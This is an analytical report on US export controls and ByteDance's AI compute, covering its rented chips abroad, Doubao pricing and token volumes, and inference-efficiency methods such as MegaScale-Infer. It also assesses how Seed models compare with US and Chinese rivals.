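The best objection is that Beijing also kept chips out, both by issuing orders to Chinese companies and by holding back H200s that Washington had approved. McGuire thought China's earlier refusal of the H20 was "almost certainly a negotiating tactic" to get something better. Washington then offered the much stronger H200, and China still did not let the chips in freely. Beijing may have been holding out for Blackwells, or it may want to do without US chips. Either way, US rules alone cannot explain why ByteDance lacked H200s in 2026.

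The H200 decision greatly weakened the controls on paper. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) calculated that the decision would cut the performance gap between controlled and uncontrolled Nvidia chips from 23.6 times to 3.54 times. But China's own restrictions helped to preserve the gap in practice.

The timing supports the case for the controls, though. ByteDance was renting H100s from Aolani in February 2025, six months before Beijing asked companies to stop ordering Nvidia chips. US rules had barred H100 sales to China since 2022, and Washington has never approved Blackwell sales there. The US controls on the chips ByteDance most wanted came before Beijing's request and were enough to send the company abroad.

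### Legal rentals as a leak

The same rentals also support the opposite complaint, that the controls are too loose. The rule was meant to keep advanced chips from Chinese AI developers, yet ByteDance, the largest of them, legally used tens of thousands, and perhaps hundreds of thousands. Scissors and Wong (2026), in *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress*, accuse Washington of "knowingly and aggressively protecting loopholes for China to exploit".

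The leak may have been much larger for ByteDance than for China as a whole. If Seed has the whole Oracle cluster, and the cluster is as large as estimated, that one rental provides about 70% of Seed's compute. Losing it would then increase OpenAI's compute lead over Seed from about 5:1 to 18:1.

Defenders of the old policy reply that renting gives the United States some control over the chips that a sale would not. Washington cannot recover an H200 from a data centre in Inner Mongolia, but it can press an operator in Johor to disconnect a customer, as the November rule is meant to do. This is a good argument about future compute, but ByteDance will keep the models it has already trained on rented chips.

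Illegal supply is a separate problem. In November Commerce blacklisted seven firms in Southeast Asia, including Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for supplying US compute to Chinese customers. Rhodium Group argues that Washington must close off smuggling and unregulated rentals whichever policy it chooses. Neither of its scenarios keeps the system under which ByteDance rented from firms like Aolani, since even the more permissive one would send Chinese customers to large US cloud companies.

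### If China lost all its rented chips

Without the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, the US lead in compute would be about 12 to 1 instead of 8.1 to 1. This assumes that they rent about 670,000 B300-equivalents, the Institute for Progress's figure, and that this is a third of all the compute they use. Their total is then about 2 million, and US companies, with 8.1 times as much, have about 16.3 million. Subtracting the rented chips leaves Chinese companies with 1.34 million.

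The calculation assumes that Chinese companies lose every rented chip at once and replace none, whether with Chinese chips, smuggled ones or rentals inside the United States, which the November rule doesn't cover. It also assumes that BIS grants no licences and that no customer qualifies for the exemptions for recommender systems and small users. These assumptions make 12 to 1 close to a worst case for China. The calculation keeps the US total the same, which assumes that the freed chips sit idle or go to customers in other countries. If US companies took them all, the US lead would be nearly 13 to 1.

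The result depends most on the share of compute that is rented. The new ratio is the old one divided by the share of compute that remains. If Chinese companies rent only a quarter of their compute, as the gap between Pilz and Khan's two ratios implies, losing it would raise the US lead to about 11 to 1. King's lower bound for Chinese rentals is also 670,000, but in H100-equivalents, or about 270,000 B300-equivalents. If Chinese companies lost that much, the ratio would rise to a little over 9 to 1.

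Rhodium Group's strict-enforcement scenario also gives 12 to 1, but it starts from a different ratio and includes wider measures, so the match is not evidence that either figure is right.

### Pushing China towards its own chips

Opponents of the controls argue that each new restriction sends more business to Chinese chipmakers. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025) linked US controls to faster chip production in China, where Huawei and Cambricon chips had begun to run strong models and, in some cases, train them. ByteDance's behaviour gives this argument some support. Blablová and Rahman noted that it still relied mainly on Nvidia in mid-2025. A year later it was buying from Iluvatar and designing its own chips, and after the November rule it moved more of its budget to Chinese suppliers.

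Orders alone do not increase production capacity, though. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, mainly because it cannot get enough high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI chip's processor. If Huawei had only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. ByteDance's agreement with CXMT could help if it covers this memory, but Epoch expects Huawei's chips to remain three to four years behind Nvidia's through 2030 even as the memory shortage eases.

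It is also hard to tell how much of the shift Washington caused. The China analyst Kyle Chan testified to the House Select Committee on the CCP that the Chinese government is "aggressively pursuing semiconductor self-sufficiency". Beijing's orders steered ByteDance towards Chinese chips even while Washington was relaxing its controls. The move in the 2027 budgets is the clearest case of a US rule redirecting ByteDance's spending, but the amount is still undecided.

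In Rhodium Group's scenarios, the US lead in compute depends on how strictly Washington enforces the controls and how well China's chip industry does. If Washington allows rentals through US cloud companies, the lead peaks at 7 to 1 in 2027. By 2030 it falls to 5 to 1 if China's chip industry stays weak, or 3 to 1 if it expands successfully. If Washington enforces the controls strictly, the lead in 2030 is 17 to 1 with a weak Chinese industry and 5 to 1 with a strong one. Rhodium thinks a muddled course between the two policies is most likely, partly because Washington fears Chinese retaliation.

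If the opponents are right that strict controls would produce a strong Chinese chip industry and permissive ones would leave it weak, Rhodium's numbers imply that the United States would lead by 5 to 1 in 2030 under either policy. Strict controls would also have given it a much larger lead in 2027. The opponents' case therefore depends on the years after 2030, when a Chinese industry that no longer needed US chips could keep growing and Washington would have little left to withhold.

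## Whether cheap serving narrows the gap with US labs

ByteDance has far less compute than the leading US developers, even with its rented chips. Efficient serving might make up for part of the shortage. If ByteDance can answer each request with fewer chips, it can charge less, win more users and revenue, and use the chips it saves to develop better models.

### Prices and usage

DeepSeek started a price war among Chinese developers in early May 2024 with its low-priced V2 model. Volcano Engine joined on 15 May, charging 0.8 yuan per million input tokens for its main Doubao model, which it advertised as 99.3% below the usual price in China. Alibaba and Baidu cut their prices within a week.

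ByteDance's best model, Doubao 2.1 Pro (also called Seed 2.1 Pro), is no longer that cheap. Released in June 2026, it costs 6 yuan per million input tokens and 30 yuan per million output tokens, according to 证券时报's *两年增长1500倍，豆包大模型，最新发布* (2026). Input costs 7.5 times the 2024 price, though the model is far more capable.

The table shows prices in dollars per million tokens. The Seed 2.1 Pro price comes from AnotherWrapper's *Seed 2.1 Pro Pricing* (2026), and the others come from a list by JadeGate (2026).

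| Model | Date of price | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed 2.1 Pro | August 2026 | $0.89 | $4.45 |
| Seed 2.0 Pro | March 2026 | $0.47 | $2.37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | March 2026 | $1.25 | $10 |
| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | March 2026 | $1.75 | $14 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (Anthropic) | March 2026 | $3 | $15 |

Seed 2.1 Pro costs nearly twice as much per token as its predecessor but 70% less than Sonnet 4.6. The US models in the table are older than Seed 2.1 Pro. Volcano Engine prefers to compare it with Claude Opus 4.6, a stronger model than Sonnet, and puts the overall saving at nearly 80%, according to 凤凰网科技's *豆包大模型2.1 Pro发布* (2026). The cost of a finished task also depends on how many tokens the model uses. If a model that is 70% cheaper per token needs twice as many tokens, the saving falls to 40%.

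In the latest count, from June 2026, Volcano Engine's president, Tan Dai, announced that Doubao models were processing more than 180 trillion tokens a day. That was 1,500 times the volume at their launch in May 2024, and about a third of the national total of over 500 trillion reported in TechNode's *China’s daily AI token usage tops 500 trillion as compute demand grows* (2026). The March figure was 120 trillion, double that of three months earlier, according to TechNode's *Doubao surpasses 120 trillion daily tokens as usage doubles in three months* (2026). Daily usage therefore grew by about 60 trillion tokens in each of two successive quarters, so the quarterly growth rate fell from 100% to 50%, although Tan saw no sign of a slowdown.

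Most of these tokens probably come from ByteDance's own apps, not from Volcano Engine's customers. CnTechPost's *ByteDance daily token usage tops 100 trillion as AI race heats up* (2026) attributed the whole March volume to the cloud business, which doesn't fit IDC's figures. IDC counted 1,944 trillion tokens on China's public clouds in all of 2025 and gave Volcano Engine 49.5% of them, an average of 2.6 trillion a day. Fortune reported that the total for the Doubao models rose that year from 12.7 trillion a day in March to more than 30 trillion in September. Unless IDC's definition leaves out a lot of paid use, cloud customers accounted for only 10% to 20% of that total.

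Comparisons with US companies often miss this difference. In late 2025, Google processed about 14 trillion tokens a day through its API, the interface that lets other companies' software use a model, and OpenAI processed about 8.6 trillion, according to SUFE's *How China overtook the US in AI token usage*. Volcano Engine's 2.6 trillion, which is smaller than either, is a closer equivalent to these figures than Doubao's 30 trillion.

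### Why the price is low

A low price can come from efficient serving, a small model, chips that would otherwise sit idle, or selling at a loss. An efficient system produces measurably more tokens from the same chip. A small model may handle everyday requests well but tends to fail on rare and difficult ones. Discounts on idle chips should disappear as demand grows, and sales below cost show up in a company's accounts.

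If several independent hosts sell the same open model at a similar price, that price probably covers the cost of serving it. This check can't be applied to Seed 2.1 Pro, because ByteDance keeps the weights private and nobody else can host it.

Recent price rises suggest that idle chips are not the main explanation. ByteDance raised the price of a 15-second Seedance 2.0 video from 0.65 yuan to about 5 yuan in less than a month, the Chinese business site Huxiu reported in May 2026. DeepSeek, which had just made a 75% discount permanent, warned in August of a large price increase. Its V4-Flash model was then processing 8 trillion tokens a day, according to 购机指南局's *曝DeepSeek计划大幅涨价* (2026).

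The Doubao assistant clearly loses money. More than 200 million people used it every day in the first half of 2026, yet it earned less than 1 million yuan a day, according to 凤凰网科技's *豆包大模型的日均tokens调用量达到180万亿* (2026). Huxiu estimated its computing cost at 130 million to 240 million yuan a day. That estimate seems to cover all 180 trillion tokens that Doubao models process daily, including those for other apps and cloud customers, but even a tenth of it would be far more than the app earned. In June ByteDance introduced paid plans for heavy users at 68 to 500 yuan a month.

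These losses don't show that Volcano Engine sells below cost. Tan said the assistant was not part of Volcano Engine's business, DoNews reported. Huxiu's estimate comes to between 0.7 and 1.3 yuan per million tokens when spread over 180 trillion tokens. Volcano Engine says customers pay an average of 1.96 yuan per million tokens to use 2.1 Pro for coding and agents, according to 张's *Token调用量增长超10倍！豆包大模型2.1上线，Seedance 2.5预计7月初正式上线*. On those numbers, the price would cover the cost of computing. But DoNews' *2亿人用不活一个豆包* (2026) estimated ByteDance's costs by multiplying tokens by Volcano Engine's list prices. If Huxiu did the same, its estimate cannot show whether the prices cover the cost.

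ByteDance as a whole earns about $4 billion a year from AI, the most any Chinese company has disclosed (Stanciuc, 2026, *ByteDance tops China’s AI revenue at $4bn, folds Lark into Doubao*). At 180 trillion tokens a day, that revenue works out to about 6 US cents, or 0.4 yuan, per million tokens, so most of the tokens must earn little or nothing. ByteDance can afford this because it made a net profit of $20 billion in the first half of 2026, as The Information reported in *ByteDance’s First-Half Profit Drops to $20 Billion, Weighed Down by AI Spending*. Most likely, the rest of the company subsidises the free assistant, while Volcano Engine's prices reflect efficiency more than subsidy.

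### How ByteDance cuts the cost of an answer

A language model is a stack of layers. In each layer, attention compares the current token with the text before it, and a feed-forward network processes the result. A mixture-of-experts model replaces the large feed-forward network with many smaller ones, called experts. For each token, a router scores the experts and chooses the best few. A model with 200 billion parameters might use only 20 billion of them for any one token, which cuts the arithmetic by about 90%.

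This makes it harder to use the chips efficiently. Chips are most efficient when they read parameters from memory once and apply them to many users' tokens together, a practice called batching. Suppose 256 tokens arrive at once and the router sends each to 8 of 256 experts. Each expert then gets only 8 tokens on average, so the chips spend most of their time reading parameters.

ByteDance's *MegaScale-Infer* system runs attention and the experts on separate groups of chips. Several attention groups send tokens to the same experts, so each expert gets a larger batch. The system also splits the work into smaller batches that move back and forth between the groups, so the attention chips can process one batch while the expert chips process another, and neither group has to wait. Because tokens must cross between the groups at every layer, the developers wrote their own communication software.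 It moved 4.2 times as much data per second as Nvidia's standard library, with 68.2% less delay.

*MegaScale-Infer* (2025) reports tests of its serving system on mixture-of-experts models with 132 billion to 317 billion parameters. Each chip generated up to 1.9 times as many tokens per second as it did with the best existing serving software. On a cluster that mixed different kinds of chips, the paper reports 1.7 times as many tokens per dollar in one passage and up to 1.86 times in another. Generating 1.9 times as many tokens per chip cuts the cost of each token by 47%, but this is the best result, not the average, and it excludes the work of reading the user's request. The method could explain part of a 70% price difference from a US model, but not all of it.

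The third method is to store results and reuse them. When a model reads a text, its attention layers compute numbers for every token. If the next request begins with the same text, the system can load those numbers instead of recomputing them. Volcano Engine charges 1.2 yuan per million tokens for such cached input, a fifth of the normal price. The method works especially well for agents, which carry out a task in many steps and resend the instructions and earlier results at each one. If 89% of an agent's tokens were cached input, 10% new input and 1% output, the average price would be 1.97 yuan per million, almost exactly what Volcano Engine advertises.

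### Why the H20 suits inference

The Institute for Progress argued in 2025 that the US government should stop sales of the H20 because the chip, though slow at training, was 20% faster than the banned H100 at inference. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered about 1.3 million H20s, worth more than $16 billion.

The H20's advantage over the H100 comes from memory bandwidth. For a model with 20 billion parameters, each stored in 8 bits and all used for every token, a chip must read 20 gigabytes to generate one token for one user. The H20 reads 4 terabytes per second and takes 5 milliseconds, while the H100 reads 3.35 terabytes per second and takes about 6. The arithmetic takes the H20 only about 0.14 milliseconds, so its slow processor hardly affects the speed.

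The H20 loses its advantage when it serves many users at once. For 100 users, both chips still read the parameters only once, but they do 100 times as much arithmetic. That arithmetic takes the H20 about 13.5 milliseconds and the H100 about 2. The H100 is limited instead by the 6 milliseconds it takes to read the parameters, so it is more than twice as fast as the H20. A service as busy as Doubao can easily fill batches of that size, so the 20% figure overstates the H20's value for much of its work.

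Batching helps less with attention, because the chip must read each user's stored history separately. The H20 therefore remains useful for long conversations. A system like *MegaScale-Infer*, which lets an operator choose a different chip for each part of the work, could use H20s for attention and faster processors for the experts.

The Institute for Progress also argued that inference chips help develop models, because developers use inference to produce training data. It proposed adding memory bandwidth to the export controls, which Washington soon did for the H20.

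### How many chips Doubao needs

Serving a model takes roughly 2 operations per active parameter per token. With an assumed 20 billion active parameters, 100 trillion tokens a day require 4 × 10^24 operations, and June's 180 trillion require 7.2 × 10^24.

A B300 can perform about 5,000 trillion dense 8-bit operations per second, or 4.3 × 10^20 a day. At full speed, about 16,700 B300s could handle June's traffic. Real systems achieve only a fraction of this speed because chips wait for data from memory and other chips, and for requests from users.

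| Share of full speed achieved | B300-equivalents for 100 trillion tokens a day | B300-equivalents for 180 trillion | 180 trillion as a share of Seed's estimated compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 93,000 | 167,000 | 48% |
| 20% | 46,000 | 83,000 | 24% |
| 40% | 23,000 | 42,000 | 12% |

If the chips run at 20% of full speed, serving Doubao would take about a quarter of the 350,000 B300-equivalents that Pilz and Khan project for Seed at the end of 2026. The true figure could be well above or below this because the number of active parameters is a guess, and doubling it doubles the result. The Doubao family also includes smaller models, which need less computing.

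The formula overstates the result by treating cached input as if the chips had to process it again, and understates it by leaving out the extra attention work for long texts and the spare chips needed for the busiest hours. Video is the hardest part to judge because a video model does a very different amount of work per token from a text model, and Tan attributed the growth in early 2026 mainly to AI video and agents.

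### Does efficiency free chips for better models?

The best argument that cheap serving narrows the gap is that inference is now a large part of developing a model. In reinforcement learning, a model generates many attempts at a problem, a checker scores them, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. If generating the attempts takes 80% of the chip time, making that step 1.9 times as fast makes the whole process about 1.6 times as fast.

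Developers also use models to write training data. Zhu Wenjia, who is responsible for post-training at ByteDance, said in a speech on 5 December 2026 that, by industry estimates, the leading labs may now train on nearly 200 trillion tokens, perhaps half of them synthetic. Zhu added that a developer might have to generate 1,000 trillion tokens to get 100 trillion good enough to use. Those 1,000 trillion tokens would equal more than five days of Doubao's total traffic in June.

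Seed particularly needs efficient inference because it has decided not to distil other companies' models. In July ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, told its researchers not to use others' outputs to gain a temporary place in the rankings, according to 钛媒体's *张一鸣的10万亿参数大模型*. Zhu gave the practical reason that a few trillion tokens of distilled data can improve a model so quickly that its developers can no longer tell whether their own pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, was any good.

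US labs can also use ByteDance's efficiency methods. ByteDance published *MegaScale-Infer*, and in 2024 it released VeRL, software for reinforcement learning that Zhu says has become widely used. DeepSeek built on another ByteDance technique, Hyper-Connections, for its V4 model. If OpenAI has five times Seed's compute and both double the tokens they get from each chip, OpenAI still has a five-to-one lead. Efficiency narrows the gap only where ByteDance has a method that its rivals lack or are slower to adopt.

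Serving also uses chips that could be used for training. Training a model with 100 billion active parameters on 200 trillion tokens would take about 1.2 × 10^26 operations. By the formula above, Doubao's traffic in June used that many operations in 17 days. Halving the compute needed for serving could therefore free a great deal for training, but only if usage stopped growing. At June's growth rate of 50% a quarter, new traffic would use up a 1.9-fold gain in less than five months.

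Extra revenue doesn't solve this problem, because ByteDance is limited by access to chips rather than money. Extra users may help more, since their requests and corrections can improve later models, though Zhu said the leading labs get more high-value data from their users. Cheap serving has also won ByteDance fewer users abroad than its volume suggests. Volcano Engine requires a Chinese phone number, according to JadeGate, which describes access from other countries as very difficult.

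### How good the models are

Volcano Engine says Seed 2.1 Pro is about as good as the US models available when it came out. The company says the model roughly equals Claude Opus 4.7 on Terminal Bench, a test of command-line work, and comes close to GPT-5.5 on SWE-Pro, a test of long programming tasks. It also says the model beats both on SciCode, a test of scientific programming, with a score of 59.8. 张 reports that the model got the highest score on GDPval, OpenAI's test of tasks from 44 occupations.

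These results come from the seller, which chose which tests to publish, and US developers have released stronger models since. Independent evidence on Seed is older. In *LLM Reasoning*, Jiang, Lu and colleagues compared 36 models on Chinese-language reasoning tasks in 2025 and ranked Doubao 1.5 Pro first overall, though OpenAI's o3 did best on basic logic and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on reasoning from context. This suggests that Seed was competitive in Chinese at the time, but it is weak evidence of how Seed compares on coding or agent tasks in late 2026.

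ByteDance's assessment of itself has become less favorable. In the December speech, Zhu said a fairly large gap separated the company from the leading labs, and cited their head start, research experience, data and resources as reasons. This is better evidence than the June test results, because a company has little reason to exaggerate its own weakness in public. However, Zhu didn't estimate the gap in months, and also said Seed's pre-training had improved quickly in 2026.

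ByteDance doesn't clearly lead within China either. In July 2026 Kimi K3, from the much smaller developer Moonshot, ranked as the most capable Chinese model. By November ByteDance's workplace product, Doubao Work, offered models from Moonshot, DeepSeek and another Chinese developer alongside ByteDance's own, according to *豆包工作日活突破800万，企业客户ARR突破20亿元* (吕, 2026). ByteDance would have less need to offer them if its Seed models were best at everything, though it may simply be doing so because customers like a choice.

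Kimi K3's ranking shows that neither having the most compute nor serving the most tokens was enough to produce China's best model. ByteDance spreads its chips across a free assistant, video generation and cloud customers, so it may not have put much more compute into its best language model than Moonshot did. Its refusal to distil may also have reduced its model's performance in the short run. Or Moonshot may simply have done better research. The ranking isn't enough to distinguish between these explanations, and it predates any Seed model trained with all the compute projected for the end of 2026.

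Seed now wants to make its next base model much larger, reportedly 5 trillion parameters (TechNode, *ByteDance reorganizes Seed foundation-model team amid reported 5 trillion-parameter model plans*, 2026). Zhu said that small models reach their limits on unusual tasks. A larger model would take more compute to serve. If it used 100 billion active parameters instead of 20 billion, handling June's traffic at 20% of full speed would take about 417,000 B300-equivalents, more than the central estimate of Seed's total compute. ByteDance would have to keep most Doubao users on smaller models or find much larger savings than *MegaScale-Infer* achieved.
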